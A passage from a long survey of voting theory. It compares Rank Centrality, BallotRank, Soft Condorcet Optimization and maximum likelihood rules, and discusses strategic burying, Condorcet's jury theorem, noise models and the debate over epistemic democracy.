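That advantage matters when voters are dishonest. Suppose all 25 voters in the second election sincerely rank A last, 15 as C-B-A and 10 as B-C-A. If they vote honestly, C wins with a score of 0.6 to B's 0.4. Some of B's supporters might respond by moving C to last place, below A, a tactic political scientists call burying.

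The tactic doesn't change the 15–10 result between C and B, but it lowers C's total against A. Under the Borda count, and therefore under maximum likelihood, B wins once six voters bury C. Rank Centrality still elects C in that case, which is the one in the table of scores. Its result changes only once nine of B's ten supporters bury C.

C's supporters can also retaliate by putting A above B. If nine voters have buried C and two of C's fifteen supporters do this, the products are 23 × 10 = 230 for B and 16 × 15 = 240 for C, so C wins again.

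Adding weak candidates makes burying easier. Bana and colleagues add two candidates, D and E, whom every voter ranks directly below A. Two voters burying C are then enough to make B win under Borda, and four are enough under their own method. With six voters burying C, Rank Centrality elects C if D and E don't run and B if they do. A party could exploit this by nominating candidates similar to one who has no chance of winning.

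### BallotRank

Todd and Volić object to convergence voting because it can fail to elect the Condorcet winner. Their rule, BallotRank, uses margins of victory instead of vote counts. When B beats A by 16–4, the token can move from A to B with a weight of 12 but never directly from B to A. A Condorcet winner has no losing margins, so the token stays there once it arrives.

The token would then end up at the Condorcet winner and stay there, and all the other candidates would tie at zero. To get a full ranking, Todd and Volić add PageRank's damping, so the token jumps to a random candidate with probability $1-d$ at each step. With the conventional $d = 0.85$, BallotRank gives C 0.846, B 0.104 and A 0.050 in the election with twenty voters.

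Damping removes the guarantee that a Condorcet winner comes first, so Todd and Volić tested BallotRank on 18,345 real contests that had one. Of these, 16,425 were online polls, and the rest were mostly public elections in the United States, Scotland and Australia. BallotRank put the Condorcet winner first in every contest at $d$ = 0.5, 0.85, 0.999 and 1. The result at $d = 1$ was guaranteed because there is no damping, but the others show that damping rarely stops a Condorcet winner from coming first in practice.

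The same data show that the choice among Condorcet methods seldom matters in public elections. Every Australian election had a Condorcet winner, as did all but 16 of the American and Scottish ones. For those 16, Todd and Volić compared BallotRank with three standard rules: minimax, ranked pairs and Schulze's method. Minimax elects the candidate whose worst defeat is smallest, and the other two resolve cycles by giving priority to large majorities. The three rules agreed with each other, apart from ties, but BallotRank agreed with them in only six of the 16.

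Todd and Volić attribute the disagreement to BallotRank's use of more information, but some of the disagreement seems to come from an error in their comparison. In a 2021 city council election in Minneapolis, Yusra Arab lost to Robin Wonsley Worlobah by 15 votes, Worlobah lost to Cam Gordon by 73, and Gordon lost to Arab by 225. All three beat everyone else. Arab's worst defeat is the smallest, so minimax should elect Arab, as BallotRank does, but the published comparison lists Worlobah as the minimax winner. In Aberdeenshire in 2022, the three leading candidates' only defeats were by 9, 14 and 70 votes, and the comparison lists the one who lost by 70 as the minimax winner. Todd and Volić define minimax by margin of defeat, and under that definition the two rules agree in at least eight of the 16 elections.

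BallotRank's scores within a cycle are also very close. With $d = 1$, its formula gives Arab 0.338 and the other two 0.331 each. The self-loops that separate the three have weights that add up to 1, while the margins are numbers of votes, so the scores would be even closer if ten times as many people had voted in the same proportions. Todd and Volić call the self-loops in convergence voting arbitrary, but enlarging those with a bigger common divisor doesn't change the scores.

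The tradeoff for BallotRank's guarantee is that the method fails ordinary monotonicity. In one example with twelve voters and four candidates, two voters move candidate a above c. This removes a's defeat by c, but a falls from second place to third. This happens because BallotRank divides each candidate's outgoing weights by their sum. Before the change, a passes about half of its weight to b and half to c. Afterwards, nearly all of it goes to b, who overtakes a. Rank Centrality uses the same divisor for every candidate, so a would keep the weight it no longer passes to c.

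### Soft Condorcet Optimization

Another way to favour Condorcet winners is to keep the scores of maximum likelihood but change what they minimise. Lanctot, Larson and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Condorcet Optimization for Ranking of General Agents*, did this in order to rank AI systems and game players, treating each task or game as a ballot. Their method gives each candidate $a$ a rating $\theta_a$ within a fixed range, such as 0 to 100, and minimises

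$$\sum_{a,b} [ab]\, \frac{1}{1 + e^{(\theta_a - \theta_b)/\tau}},$$

where $[ab]$ is again the number of ballots that rank $a$ above $b$, and $\tau$ sets how sharply the penalty changes. Each term is close to 0 if the ratings agree with those ballots and close to 1 if they disagree. The sum is therefore a smooth version of the number of pairwise disagreements between the ballots and the final ranking.

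Maximum likelihood minimises a similar sum, but its penalty keeps growing as the ratings move further from a voter's preference, so a lopsided result can outweigh several narrow ones. With the new penalty, the ratings affect a pair's contribution only through the majority's margin. Raising a Condorcet winner's rating reduces the penalty for every pair that includes them, so the best solution puts that candidate at the top of the range.

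Lanctot and colleagues show the difference with the five ballots discussed earlier, three C-A-B and two A-B-C. Elo, the chess rating system based on the BTL formula, ranks A first, while their method ranks C first.

The guarantee applies only to the best solution, and gradient descent, the usual search method, can get stuck before reaching it. The search was tested on 12,680 sets of rankings from PrefLib, a public archive. When there was a Condorcet winner, the search ranked it first in 92 to 100 per cent of cases across the groups of data with up to 500 candidates, but in only 56 per cent of cases with more than 500.

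The ratings also no longer measure strength. A Condorcet winner gets the maximum rating whether it wins every comparison by one vote or by a thousand, so only the order is informative.

Soft Condorcet Optimization predicted new results slightly better than Elo. Lanctot and colleagues used both methods to rank 52,958 players of the board game Diplomacy from about 28,000 seven-player games, then tested the rankings on 3,000 other games. Of the 21 pairs of players in each game, Elo put an average of 8.34 in the wrong order, and Soft Condorcet Optimization 8.10.

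## Which voting rules are estimates of a correct answer?

When voters are trying to identify the better of two candidates, majority rule gives the best guess if they judge independently and are right more than half the time. With three or more candidates, the best guess depends on the kind of mistakes voters make. Given enough ballots, Rank Centrality finds the correct order under many patterns of independent mistakes, though it does not give the best guess under any single pattern. All of this assumes that a correct answer exists, which may not be true of some elections.

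### The jury theorem

Condorcet argued in 1785 that a majority can be more reliable than its members. Suppose each voter picks the better of two candidates with probability 0.6, independently of the others. With three voters, all are right with probability 0.216 and exactly two with probability 0.432, so the majority is right 64.8 per cent of the time. The table gives the same calculation for larger groups and other levels of accuracy.

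| Each voter is right | 3 voters | 101 voters | 10,001 voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 64.8% | 98% | nearly 100% |
| 51% | 51.5% | 58% | 98% |
| 49% | 48.5% | 42% | 2% |

According to Condorcet's jury theorem, the majority's chance of being right approaches 1 as the group grows if voters are right more than half the time, and 0 if they are right less than half the time.

Voters' independence matters as much as their accuracy. If misleading news reports lead every voter to the wrong answer one time in ten, the majority is wrong at least that often, however many people vote.

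*Lecture Notes on Voting Theory* (2021) presents majority rule as a maximum likelihood estimate. If $p$ is each voter's chance of being right, a candidate who wins by a margin of $m$ votes is more likely than the other to be the better one by a factor of

$$\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^m.$$

In the election with twenty voters, C beat B by 11–9. With $p = 0.6$, this result multiplies the odds that C is better by $1.5^2 = 2.25$. If the two were equally likely to be better beforehand, C is now better with probability 69 per cent. A result of 1,001–999 would give the same probability, because opposing votes cancel one for one when $p$ is known.

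### The most likely ranking and the most likely winner

For more than two candidates, Condorcet imagined a voter who judges each pair separately and gets each judgement right with the same probability $p$. If the judgements form a cycle, the voter starts again. Statisticians now call this the Mallows model.

A ballot that disagrees with the correct ranking on $d$ pairs then has a probability proportional to $\varphi^d$, where $\varphi = (1-p)/p$. If ballots are independent, their probabilities multiply and the exponents add, so the most likely ranking is the one with the fewest disagreements in total across all ballots. John Kemeny proposed this rule in 1959 without using Condorcet's model, and Young (1988) showed in *Condorcet's Theory of Voting* that it solves Condorcet's problem.

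For the twenty voters, the ranking C-B-A disagrees with 4 judgements on B and A, 8 on C and A, and 9 on C and B, which makes 21 of the 60. The other rankings do worse:

| Ranking | C-B-A | B-C-A | B-A-C | C-A-B | A-C-B | A-B-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreements | 21 | 23 | 27 | 33 | 37 | 39 |

Kemeny's rule gives C-B-A for any $p$ above one half, but C is not necessarily the candidate most likely to be best. Each candidate is first in two of the six possible rankings; C, for example, is first in C-B-A and C-A-B. If all six rankings are equally likely beforehand, the chance that C is best is proportional to $\varphi^{21} + \varphi^{33}$, and the chance that B is best is proportional to $\varphi^{23} + \varphi^{27}$.

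| Each judgement is right | A is best | B is best | C is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 23.3% | 39.4% | 37.3% |
| 55% | 3.2% | 45.6% | 51.3% |
| 60% | 0.1% | 34.5% | 65.3% |

B is more likely to be the best candidate if $p$ is below about 0.535, and C is more likely if $p$ is above that. When voters are accurate, only the best-fitting ranking matters much, and it puts C first. When voters are barely better than chance, the other rankings matter too. C-A-B fits poorly, which counts against C, while both rankings that put B first fit fairly well.

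Young showed that when $p$ is close to one half, the Borda winner is always the best guess. In that case $\varphi^d$ is approximately $1 - (1-\varphi)d$, so the comparison between candidates depends on the total number of disagreements over all the rankings that put each candidate first. These rankings contain every order of the other candidates equally often, so judgements among the others add the same total for every candidate. The totals therefore differ only because of each candidate's own pairwise losses, and the candidate with the fewest losses is the Borda winner. Here B has 15 losses, C has 17 and A has 28.

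The first row of the table is a counterexample to Condorcet's claim that the Condorcet winner, here C, is the candidate most likely to be best.

### Two kinds of mistakes

Under the BTL model, voters confuse two candidates more often when the candidates are closer in strength. If the scores are 100, 99 and 1, a vote between the top two is almost a coin toss, but each of them beats the last about 99 per cent of the time. Condorcet's model has no scores, so voters confuse neighbours in the correct ranking equally often, whether the two are nearly equal or far apart in strength.

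Distance in the ranking makes some difference, because throwing out cyclic judgements removes some errors. With three candidates and $p = 0.6$, a ballot puts neighbours in the right order 60 per cent of the time and the best above the worst 66 per cent of the time. But this difference depends only on the candidates' positions, so the model cannot represent a large gap between first and second and a small one between second and third.

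This is why the two models give different results for the twenty ballots. In Condorcet's model, B's 16–4 win over A is strong evidence that B belongs above A, but little evidence about how B compares with C. In the BTL model, it is also evidence that B is *much* stronger than A. C beat A only 12–8, so B looks stronger than C when each is compared with A, and this outweighs C's 11–9 win over B. Maximum likelihood under BTL therefore puts B first. The Plackett–Luce model, fitted to whole ballots instead of pairs, also puts B first, with scores of about 0.45 for B, 0.38 for C and 0.17 for A.

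### The merging test

In *Common Voting Rules as Maximum Likelihood Estimators*, Conitzer and Sandholm (2005) started from common voting rules rather than from a noise model. For each rule, they asked whether any noise model makes its output the maximum likelihood estimate of the correct answer. They considered only models in which ballots are independent and follow the same probabilities, given the correct answer.

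Without independence the question is trivial, because for any rule there is a model that assigns probability zero to every set of ballots that would lead the rule to a wrong answer.

A scoring rule gives a fixed number of points for each place on the ballot. One suitable model makes the probability of a ballot proportional to $2^s$, where $s$ is the number of points the ballot gives to the truly best candidate. The product of these probabilities over all the ballots is proportional to 2 to the power of that candidate's total, so the candidate with the most points is the most likely to be best. With Borda points and three candidates, a voter puts the best candidate first, second or last with probabilities 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7. B, with 25 points to C's 23, would then be four times as likely as C to be best.

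To show that a rule is not a maximum likelihood estimate, Conitzer and Sandholm merge two electorates for which the rule picks the same answer. If the rule is a maximum likelihood estimate, that answer maximises the probability of each electorate's ballots. The probability of all the ballots together is the product of these two probabilities, so the same answer maximises it too. A rule that changes its answer after the merger therefore cannot be a maximum likelihood estimate under any model with independent ballots.

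Their results depend on whether the rule has to estimate the best candidate or the whole ranking:

| Rule | Best candidate | Whole ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring rules, including plurality and Borda | yes | yes |
| Single transferable vote | no | yes |
| Bucklin, Copeland, maximin, ranked pairs | no | no |

Plurality counts only first places. The single transferable vote repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the fewest first places and transfers those ballots to their next choices. The rules in the last row compare majorities, except for Bucklin, which counts how far down the ballots one has to go before a candidate has majority support. Maximin, in the same row, is another name for minimax.

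A rule can get a "yes" in this table even if its noise model, the assumption about how voters make mistakes, is unrealistic. The model for the single transferable vote assumes that some mistakes are vastly less likely than others, in a pattern that few voters would follow. Conitzer and Sandholm leave open how reasonable their noise models are.

### Rank Centrality fails the test

The test requires two electorates with the same winner, and the two districts merged in the last section had different winners, so we use a new example. In the first electorate, which has 11 voters, four rank the candidates A-C-B, four rank them B-A-C and three rank them C-B-A. In the second, which has 8 voters, five rank them A-B-C and three rank them B-C-A. The table gives the products of pairwise wins that determine Rank Centrality's order.

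| Electorate | A | B | C | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4 × 8 = 32 | 7 × 4 = 28 | 3 × 7 = 21 | A, B, C |
| Second | 5 × 5 = 25 | 3 × 8 = 24 | 3 × 0 = 0 | A, B, C |
| Merged | 9 × 13 = 117 | 10 × 12 = 120 | 6 × 7 = 42 | B, A, C |

Rank Centrality gives both electorates the same winner and the same full ranking, but merging the electorates changes the winner and the ranking. So no noise model with independent ballots makes Rank Centrality the maximum likelihood estimate of the best candidate or of the ranking.

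Some voting rules treat all candidates alike and never let a small enough group of extra voters overturn a clear winner. Young proved in 1975 that, among these rules, only scoring rules pass the merging test. Berker, Armstrong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Designing Rules to Pick a Rule* that no other rule of this type can therefore be a maximum likelihood estimate of the winner.

Rank Centrality meets both conditions on complete ballots. It also uses only pairwise counts, and Borda is the only scoring rule that does. The two ballots A-B-C and C-B-A tie every pair 1–1, and so do the two ballots A-C-B and B-C-A, so a rule based on pairwise counts must treat the two cases identically. A scoring rule with 1 point for first place, $s$ for second and 0 for last gives A 1 point in both cases, but gives B $2s$ in the first and 1 in the second. The results match only if $s = 1/2$, which is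 the Borda count. Since Rank Centrality sometimes elects someone other than the Borda winner, it isn't a scoring rule.

### Why it can still find the truth

This seems to clash with the proofs that Rank Centrality approaches the true scores under the BTL model. It doesn't, for two reasons.

In Conitzer and Sandholm's models, the only unknown is the best candidate or the correct ranking, and it determines the probability of every ballot. Under the BTL and Plackett–Luce models, many different sets of scores give the same ranking. For example, scores of 4, 2 and 1 give the same ranking as scores of 100, 99 and 1, but quite different ballot probabilities. The merging argument therefore doesn't apply to the order of the estimated scores. Even maximum likelihood under BTL can reverse two candidates when sets of votes are merged, if some pairs are compared more often than others.

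The other reason is that a rule can approach the correct ranking as ballots accumulate without giving the best guess for every set of ballots. Suppose we knew that three candidates' scores were 4, 2 and 1 but not which candidate had which. This is a model of Conitzer and Sandholm's kind, and its maximum likelihood ranking would sometimes differ from Rank Centrality's. Rank Centrality would still settle on the correct ranking with enough ballots, but it would make more mistakes along the way than maximum likelihood would.

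Failures of the merging test also become rare when the samples are large and come from one source. In the example, A leads B only narrowly, by 32 to 28 and by 25 to 24. If two large electorates vote according to the same BTL scores, and no two scores are equal, each will almost certainly produce the correct order, and so will the two combined.

Rank Centrality therefore can't be claimed to be the most efficient way to use the ballots, which is consistent with its larger standard errors under BTL.

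### Rules for unknown noise

Nobody knows the noise model of a real electorate, and a rule that is ideal for one model may do badly under another. In *When Do Noisy Votes Reveal the Truth?*, Caragiannis, Procaccia and Shah (2015) therefore used a less demanding standard. They asked how many ballots a rule needs before it probably returns the correct ranking.

Under Condorcet's model, Kemeny's rule with random tie-breaking needs no more ballots than any other rule to find the correct ranking, but many rules come close. Whenever the pairwise majorities form a consistent ranking, Kemeny's rule, Copeland's method, ranked pairs and Schulze's method all return it. Caragiannis and colleagues prove that for every rule with this property, the number of ballots needed grows only logarithmically with the number of candidates. With $p = 0.6$, about 340 ballots are enough to rank ten candidates correctly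 95 per cent of the time, and about 455 for thirty, by a standard probability bound.

Plurality is far worse at this task. With thirty candidates and $p = 0.6$, only about one ballot in 150,000 puts either of the two weakest candidates first. Without such ballots, first-place counts can't show which of the two is weaker. The number of ballots plurality needs grows exponentially with the number of candidates. This matters less if we only want to find the winner, since strong candidates get plenty of first places.

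Caragiannis and colleagues then drop Condorcet's formula and assume only that a ballot becomes less likely the more pairs it gets wrong. They prove that two large families of rules find the correct ranking under every such model, given unlimited ballots. One family contains the rules that follow consistent majorities, and the other contains rules based on positions, including all scoring rules. A rule in the second family must rank A above B if more voters place A than B among their top $j$ for every $j$ less than the number of candidates, provided that such comparisons settle the order of all the candidates.

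No rule belongs to both families, as an example with eleven voters shows. Four rank the candidates A-B-C, two B-A-C, three B-C-A and two C-A-B. Majorities prefer A to B and both to C, which gives the order A, B, C. But B has more first places than A (5 to 4) and more places in the top two (9 to 8), so any scoring by position gives B, A, C. Rank Centrality also gives B, A, C, as does multiplying each candidate's votes against the other two (45 for B, 36 for A and 10 for C).

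Rank Centrality doesn't always agree with the majorities, but it also finds the correct ranking under all these models. Suppose $i$ is truly better than $j$, and take any ballot that places $j$ above some third candidate $k$ and $k$ above $i$. Swapping $i$ and $j$ gives a ballot that has fewer mistakes and is therefore more common. So $i$ beats $k$ more often than $j$ does, for every $k$, and by the same swap $i$ beats $j$ more than half the time. The balance-of-flows argument under strong stochastic transitivity used only these facts to show that $i$ gets the higher score, so it applies here too.

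*Modal Ranking* (Caragiannis, Procaccia and Shah, 2014) shows that only one rule in a large family withstands any reasonable type of noise. It returns the ranking that appears on the most ballots. Exact rankings seldom repeat, so this rule needs many ballots. With ten candidates and Condorcet noise at $p = 0.6$, the correct ranking appears on only about one ballot in 4,200, and each of the nine rankings that swap one adjacent pair is two thirds as common. By a rough calculation, the rule would need several hundred thousand ballots to identify the correct ranking reliably, compared with 340 for a rule that follows majorities.

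### Puzzles and dots

Measuring how real voters err requires questions with known answers. In *Better Human Computation Through Principled Voting*, Mao, Procaccia and Chen (2013) recruited about 1,300 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and gave them two kinds of ranking problem at ten cents each.

In one task, people ranked four sliding-tile puzzles by how few moves each needed to reach the solution. A computer had worked out the true numbers, which were always three apart, such as 7, 10, 13 and 16. In the other, people ranked four pictures by their number of dots. The pictures had 200 dots or slightly more, too many to count comfortably, with steps of 3, 5, 7 or 9 between them. Each task had four levels of difficulty, with 40 sets of objects per level and about 20 people ranking each set, for a total of roughly 6,400 rankings.

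Mao and colleagues drew random groups of ten voters and applied five methods: plurality, Borda, Kemeny, maximin and a fit of the Thurstone–Mosteller model. They had also simulated voters under Condorcet's and Thurstone's noise models, again with ten voters and four objects, to see what theory predicts.

| Task | Simulated voters | Real voters |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the best object | plurality worst, Borda usually best | Borda among the worst, plurality never worst |
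| Ranking all four | plurality and maximin poor, Borda usually best | plurality and maximin poor, no clear winner among the rest |

The simulations' predictions held for full rankings but not for winners. A rule that should, in theory, have been good at finding the best object was among the least accurate at doing so. This result also matters for the BTL model, because the model's maximum likelihood order on complete ballots is the Borda order. Mao and colleagues did not test Rank Centrality.

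A mismatch with the theory is easy to explain for the puzzles. Some people glanced at the pictures, some moved tiles around on paper, and a few wrote a program to solve the problem exactly. Neither Condorcet's model nor Thurstone's allows for such differences in skill. Mao and colleagues found the mismatch in the dot task more surprising because that task left little room for effort or strategy.

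The result deserves some caution because the differences between rules in finding the best object were statistically significant only at some levels of difficulty, and all the groups of ten at a given level came from the same 40 sets. A preliminary version, *Social Choice for Human Computation*, had reported that complex rules significantly outperformed simple ones. The 2013 article replaced it and corrected an error in how the Kemeny rule broke ties.

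The experiments do count against Condorcet's assumption that voters are equally accurate on every pair. People made more mistakes when the numbers of dots were closer together, as they would under BTL. But since the objects in each set were evenly spaced, the experiments could not show how much a method gains by allowing for unequal gaps.

### Letting the ballots choose the rule

If theory doesn't settle which rule suits a group of voters, their ballots may help us choose one. Berker and colleagues propose splitting the voters at random into two halves, applying each rule under consideration to both halves, and counting the pairs that the two resulting rankings order differently. A pair tied in either ranking counts as half a disagreement. After many random splits, they apply the rule with the lowest average disagreement to all the ballots.

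A rule that responds mostly to noise should give different answers in the two halves. Suppose voters know their favourite but fill in the rest of the ballot at random. Borda counts those random rankings, while plurality counts only first choices. Berker and colleagues prove that, with enough such ballots and a clear order among the first-place totals, their method chooses plurality from any finite list of scoring rules that includes it.

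The method was tested on simulated ballots with a known correct ranking, using 100 voters and 100 items, with ten items on each ballot. When the ballots followed Condorcet's model, Kemeny's rule was both the most consistent and the closest to the truth. When they followed the Plackett–Luce model, maximum likelihood under that model was best on both measures. The method would therefore have found the right estimator without knowing the noise model.

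With real ballots, the correct ranking is unknown, so voting rules can only be judged by their consistency. Astronomers who apply for time on the ALMA radio telescope in Chile rank ten of each other's proposals, and one round had 1,635 proposals. Plackett–Luce maximum likelihood, Borda and a scoring rule optimised for the data were about equally consistent. Kemeny's rule was notably less so, though the search for the Kemeny ranking was limited to 15 minutes per split of the data. Trimming each proposal's highest and lowest rank before applying Borda, which others had suggested as an improvement, made the results less consistent. In Formula One, season rankings became more consistent after both changes to the points system, in 2003 and 2010.

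A voting rule can be consistent without being accurate. For example, a rule that always returned the same order would be perfectly consistent. Berker and colleagues exclude it by admitting only rules that treat all candidates alike, but less obvious biases can remain. If most voters share a mistaken belief about a candidate, both halves of the votes will reflect it, and a rule that reproduces the mistake will score very well.

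The method is also less informative for large elections. Berker and colleagues applied it to 25 American city elections with between 2,477 and 262,312 voters. In 21 of them, at least one rule gave the same result for both halves in every split. This is expected when both halves are huge and nearly identical, and several rules can then be perfectly consistent while electing different people.

Choosing the rule after seeing the ballots can also harm a candidate who gains support, because the extra support may change which rule the method selects. Berker and colleagues study methods that treat voters equally and reverse the chosen scoring rule when all ballots are reversed, so that plurality becomes a rule that counts last places. They prove that no such method can guarantee that moving up on a ballot never hurts a candidate, even if every rule it can choose from guarantees this. In their experiments,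 such harm was typically rare.

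## Do candidates have a true quality for votes to reveal?

Some things people vote on have a true quality. A sliding-tile puzzle, for example, takes a certain number of moves to solve, whatever anyone believes. A political candidate has a true quality only if some standard makes one candidate better than another regardless of the votes, and philosophers disagree about whether such a standard exists. If it does, votes reveal the better candidate only when voters try to apply it and their mistakes mostly cancel out. Rank Centrality can't show whether the standard exists, because it calculates the same scores from the same ballots either way.

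The designers of these methods disagree about what the scores are for. Negahban and colleagues assume that true scores exist and try to discover them. One of their examples is TrueSkill, Microsoft's rating system for online games, which assumes that each player has an inherent skill. They recommend Rank Centrality for applications where the BTL model "makes sense" and mention combining social opinions as a possible use, which leaves open whether elections qualify.

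Bana and colleagues want a good aggregation of voters' preferences, and call the objective qualities of the options "entirely irrelevant" to it. Todd and Volić make the same distinction, and consider work on estimating qualities "far apart in intent and spirit" from their own. In BallotRank, they compare the scores to a liquid, representing something like a social consensus, that flows between the candidates and collects at the popular ones.

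### The case for a correct answer

*Epistemic Democracy* (List and Goodin, 2001) sets out the two positions in their pure forms. On the epistemic view, there is a fact about which outcome is best, and a good voting rule tends to select that outcome. On the procedural view, there is no such fact, and the best outcome is whatever a proper procedure produces. The preference-aggregation view is the procedural view applied to counting votes. With two candidates, nearly everyone on both sides recommends majority rule, so the dispute affects the choice of rule only with three or more.

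The philosopher Joshua Cohen gave the epistemic view its standard form in 1986. Schwartzberg (2015), in *Epistemic Democracy and its Challenges*, quotes its three elements:

- There is a standard of correct decisions, such as an account of justice or the common good, that does not depend on the result of the vote.
- A vote expresses a belief about which policy meets that standard, rather than a personal preference.
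- People adjust their beliefs partly in response to what others believe.

Cohen took his standard from the philosopher John Rawls, who called for equal basic liberties, fair equality of opportunity, and inequalities only where they benefit the worst off. A less ambitious standard would also work. If the people of a town agree that a mayor should reduce homelessness and keep the buses running, one candidate would probably do this better than the others, even though nobody can observe what the losers would have done.

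A true quality in this sense is different from a BTL score. Votes on ice cream flavours might fit the BTL model closely without any flavour being the correct one, and one candidate might be the best for mayor even if voters' choices did not fit the model.

For votes to be evidence, voters have to be more likely to pick the correct option than any other. List and Goodin prove that this is enough for first-place voting among any number of options, so voters needn't be right more than half the time, as Condorcet's jury theorem requires. Suppose there are five options, and each voter picks the correct one with probability 0.3, three others with probability 0.2 each and the last with probability 0.1. The correct option then wins 65 per cent of the time with 51 voters and 98 per cent of the time with 301. A smaller advantage takes many more voters to show. With three options and probabilities of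 0.34, 0.33 and 0.33, the correct option wins only 49 per cent of the time even with 1,001 voters.

Cohen did not expect voters to meet this requirement automatically. He thought the jury theorem was likely to apply where institutions promote public debate and political information, citizens vote on the common good, and the public can see that the system tends to produce good outcomes.

### Objections and replies

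If one candidate's policies would lower rents, a tenant may vote for that candidate and a landlord for another without either being mistaken. When votes express conflicting interests like these, voters aren't answering a shared question, and averaging their votes doesn't remove an error. Franz Dietrich contrasts elections with criminal trials, where a conviction is correct if and only if the defendant is guilty. He calls the assumption that there is a correct option "more critical" for a choice between political candidates.

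One reply is Jean-Jacques Rousseau's 1762 claim that a popular assembly is asked whether a law conforms to the general will, not whether it approves of the law. This is more convincing as advice to voters than as a description of how they vote, and we can't tell from the ballots which question people answered.

Another reply is that selfish votes can still be evidence of what benefits most people. If 60 per cent of voters would gain from A's victory and the rest from B's, and each voter recognises their own interest 70 per cent of the time, A can expect 54 per cent of the vote. The correct answer here is a fact about voters' interests. The argument doesn't show that A is better overall, because those who would gain from B's victory might each have much more at stake.

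Voters also share sources of error, such as newspapers, parties and friends. Rawls rejected the use of the jury theorem in politics because people who discuss a question do not vote independently, and Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012), in *Epistemic Democracy with Defensible Premises*, call the theorem inapplicable in its current form. Even a small dependence matters in a large electorate. If the errors of any two voters have a correlation of $\rho$, then $n$ votes are about as informative as

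$$\frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With a correlation of only 0.01, a million votes are worth about 100.

In reply, the philosopher David Estlund argued in 1994 that voters can discuss the question, and even defer somewhat to opinion leaders, without losing the independence that the theorem requires. List and Goodin add that versions of the theorem hold under certain kinds of dependence. These replies support the claim that a group can judge better than its members, but they give less support to the claim that an electorate of millions is almost certainly right.

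Strategic voting is a problem for both views, because false ballots mislead anyone looking for the best candidate and anyone trying to combine voters' wishes. When six voters buried C in the 25-voter election, they ranked A above C, though none of them believed A was better or wanted A to win. Voters who only want the group to be right have less reason to vote strategically, although List and Goodin describe the research on strategic voting in juries as mixed.

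The lack of an outside check is a harder problem for the epistemic view. Robert Goodin considers a large vote that splits 60 to 40 on whether a proposition is true. If the jury theorem's assumptions hold, voters are right either 60 or 40 per cent of the time, but we can't tell which from the vote alone. Goodin thinks it is considerable progress to narrow the possibilities to two, because other evidence about voters' competence might decide between them.

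The same ambiguity affects BTL scores. Suppose candidates P, Q and R have qualities in governing of 4, 2 and 1, but voters tend to prefer the worse candidate, so that R beats P four times in five, while R beats Q and Q beats P two times in three. The BTL model fits these votes perfectly, with scores of 1/4, 1/2 and 1 for P, Q and R. Rank Centrality would recover those scores within its error bounds, but it would rank the worst candidate first. Testing whether votes fit the BTL model therefore can't show whether the scores measure quality.

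Schwartzberg urges epistemic democrats to test their models against evidence. She prefers to drop the independent standard of correctness but keep the idea that votes express judgements. On her view, an election deserves respect because citizens have judged the candidates, whether or not there was a correct answer.

The political scientist William Riker went further in *Liberalism Against Populism* (1982). Because different voting rules can produce different winners from the same preferences, he concluded that election results are arbitrary and that there is no coherent popular will for them to express. He thought elections were useful mainly for removing officials. Cohen's article was partly a reply to Riker, as was one by Jules Coleman and John Ferejohn. If the popular will is a fact and a vote is imperfect evidence of it, it can exist even when two rules produce different winners.

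But then we need a reason to trust one method over another. In the twenty-voter example, the most likely ranking under Condorcet's noise model puts C first, while the maximum likelihood scores under BTL put B first. List and Goodin find that with more than about 50 voters, common rules identify the correct option almost equally often. This is reassuring if voters are right often enough, but Riker's followers would question that assumption.

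Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem concerns how to combine rankings fairly and does not assume that any ranking is correct. Negahban and colleagues say that their problem is even harder than Arrow's, because he assumed that all the rankings were known, while they see only some comparisons. This mixes up two kinds of difficulty, since more data would solve their problem but Arrow's remains even when every ballot is available. The BTL model avoids Arrow's problem by assuming that one set of scores describes every voter. If no two scores are equal, majorities in a large electorate almost never form a cycle, and majority rule can then meet all of Arrow's conditions. If voters belong to blocs with different scores, cycles can occur.

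### Scores as descriptions of voters

A score can also simply describe the people who voted. In the election with twenty voters, B won 25 of 40 pairwise comparisons. So if we pick a voter and one of B's rivals at random, the voter prefers B with probability 62.5 per cent. The figures for C and A are 57.5 and 30 per cent. These statements are true whether or not B would govern well or ought to win.

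Rank Centrality's scores also describe the ballots accurately, though their usefulness is less clear. B's score of 0.426 is the long-run share of rounds that B spends as tentative winner in Bana and colleagues' imaginary series of challenges.

When some comparisons are missing, a description needs a model to fill the gaps. *3D GameDev Arena* (2026) has people play two browser games built by different AI coding agents and vote for the better one. It fits BTL scores to the votes, then reports each agent's expected win rate against an average opponent, which is

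$$\frac{100}{n-1} \sum_{j \neq i} \frac{w_i}{w_i + w_j}.$$

If every pair meets equally often, the formula with maximum likelihood scores gives exactly the percentage of comparisons that $i$ won, because those scores make expected wins equal actual wins. The benchmark's own scores would differ slightly because it uses regularisation. If the schedule is uneven, the formula adjusts for the strength of the opponents and estimates what the percentage would have been under an even one.

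Such a description depends on which candidates are running as well as on the voters. If a near-copy of A joined the election and all twenty voters ranked it next to A, B's average would rise from 62.5 to 68.3 per cent, even though nobody had changed their mind about B.

### Voters' welfare as the target

How often people prefer a candidate doesn't show how much they care. *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (Alipour and Goyal, 2026) assumes that voter $i$ would get a utility $u_{ij}$ between 0 and 1 from candidate $j$. The best candidate has the highest average utility. This definition gives a correct answer, but the answer depends on the voters and may be different in another electorate.

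Voters in this model submit rankings that only roughly reflect their utilities. The rankings follow the Plackett–Luce model, with a separate set of scores $e^{\beta u_{ij}}$ for each voter. A larger $\beta$ means less noise. Voter $i$ ranks A above B with probability

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(u_{iA} - u_{iB})}}.$$

Noise is useful because it carries information about how strongly voters prefer one candidate to another. Suppose 60 per cent of voters slightly prefer A, with utilities of 0.6 for A and 0.5 for B, and the rest get 0 from A and 1 from B. B has the higher average utility, 0.70 to 0.36. If everyone voted for the candidate they prefer, A would win by 60 to 40. With noisy voting at $\beta = 5$, the voters who slightly prefer A often vote for B, while B's supporters almost never vote for A, so B wins by about 62 to 38.

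Alipour and Goyal measure a rule by its distortion, which is the best candidate's average utility divided by the winner's, in the worst case for a very large electorate. For the Borda count and for Copeland's method, which counts how many rivals a candidate beats, they prove that the distortion is at most

$$\beta\, \frac{1 + e^{-\beta}}{1 - e^{-\beta}}.$$

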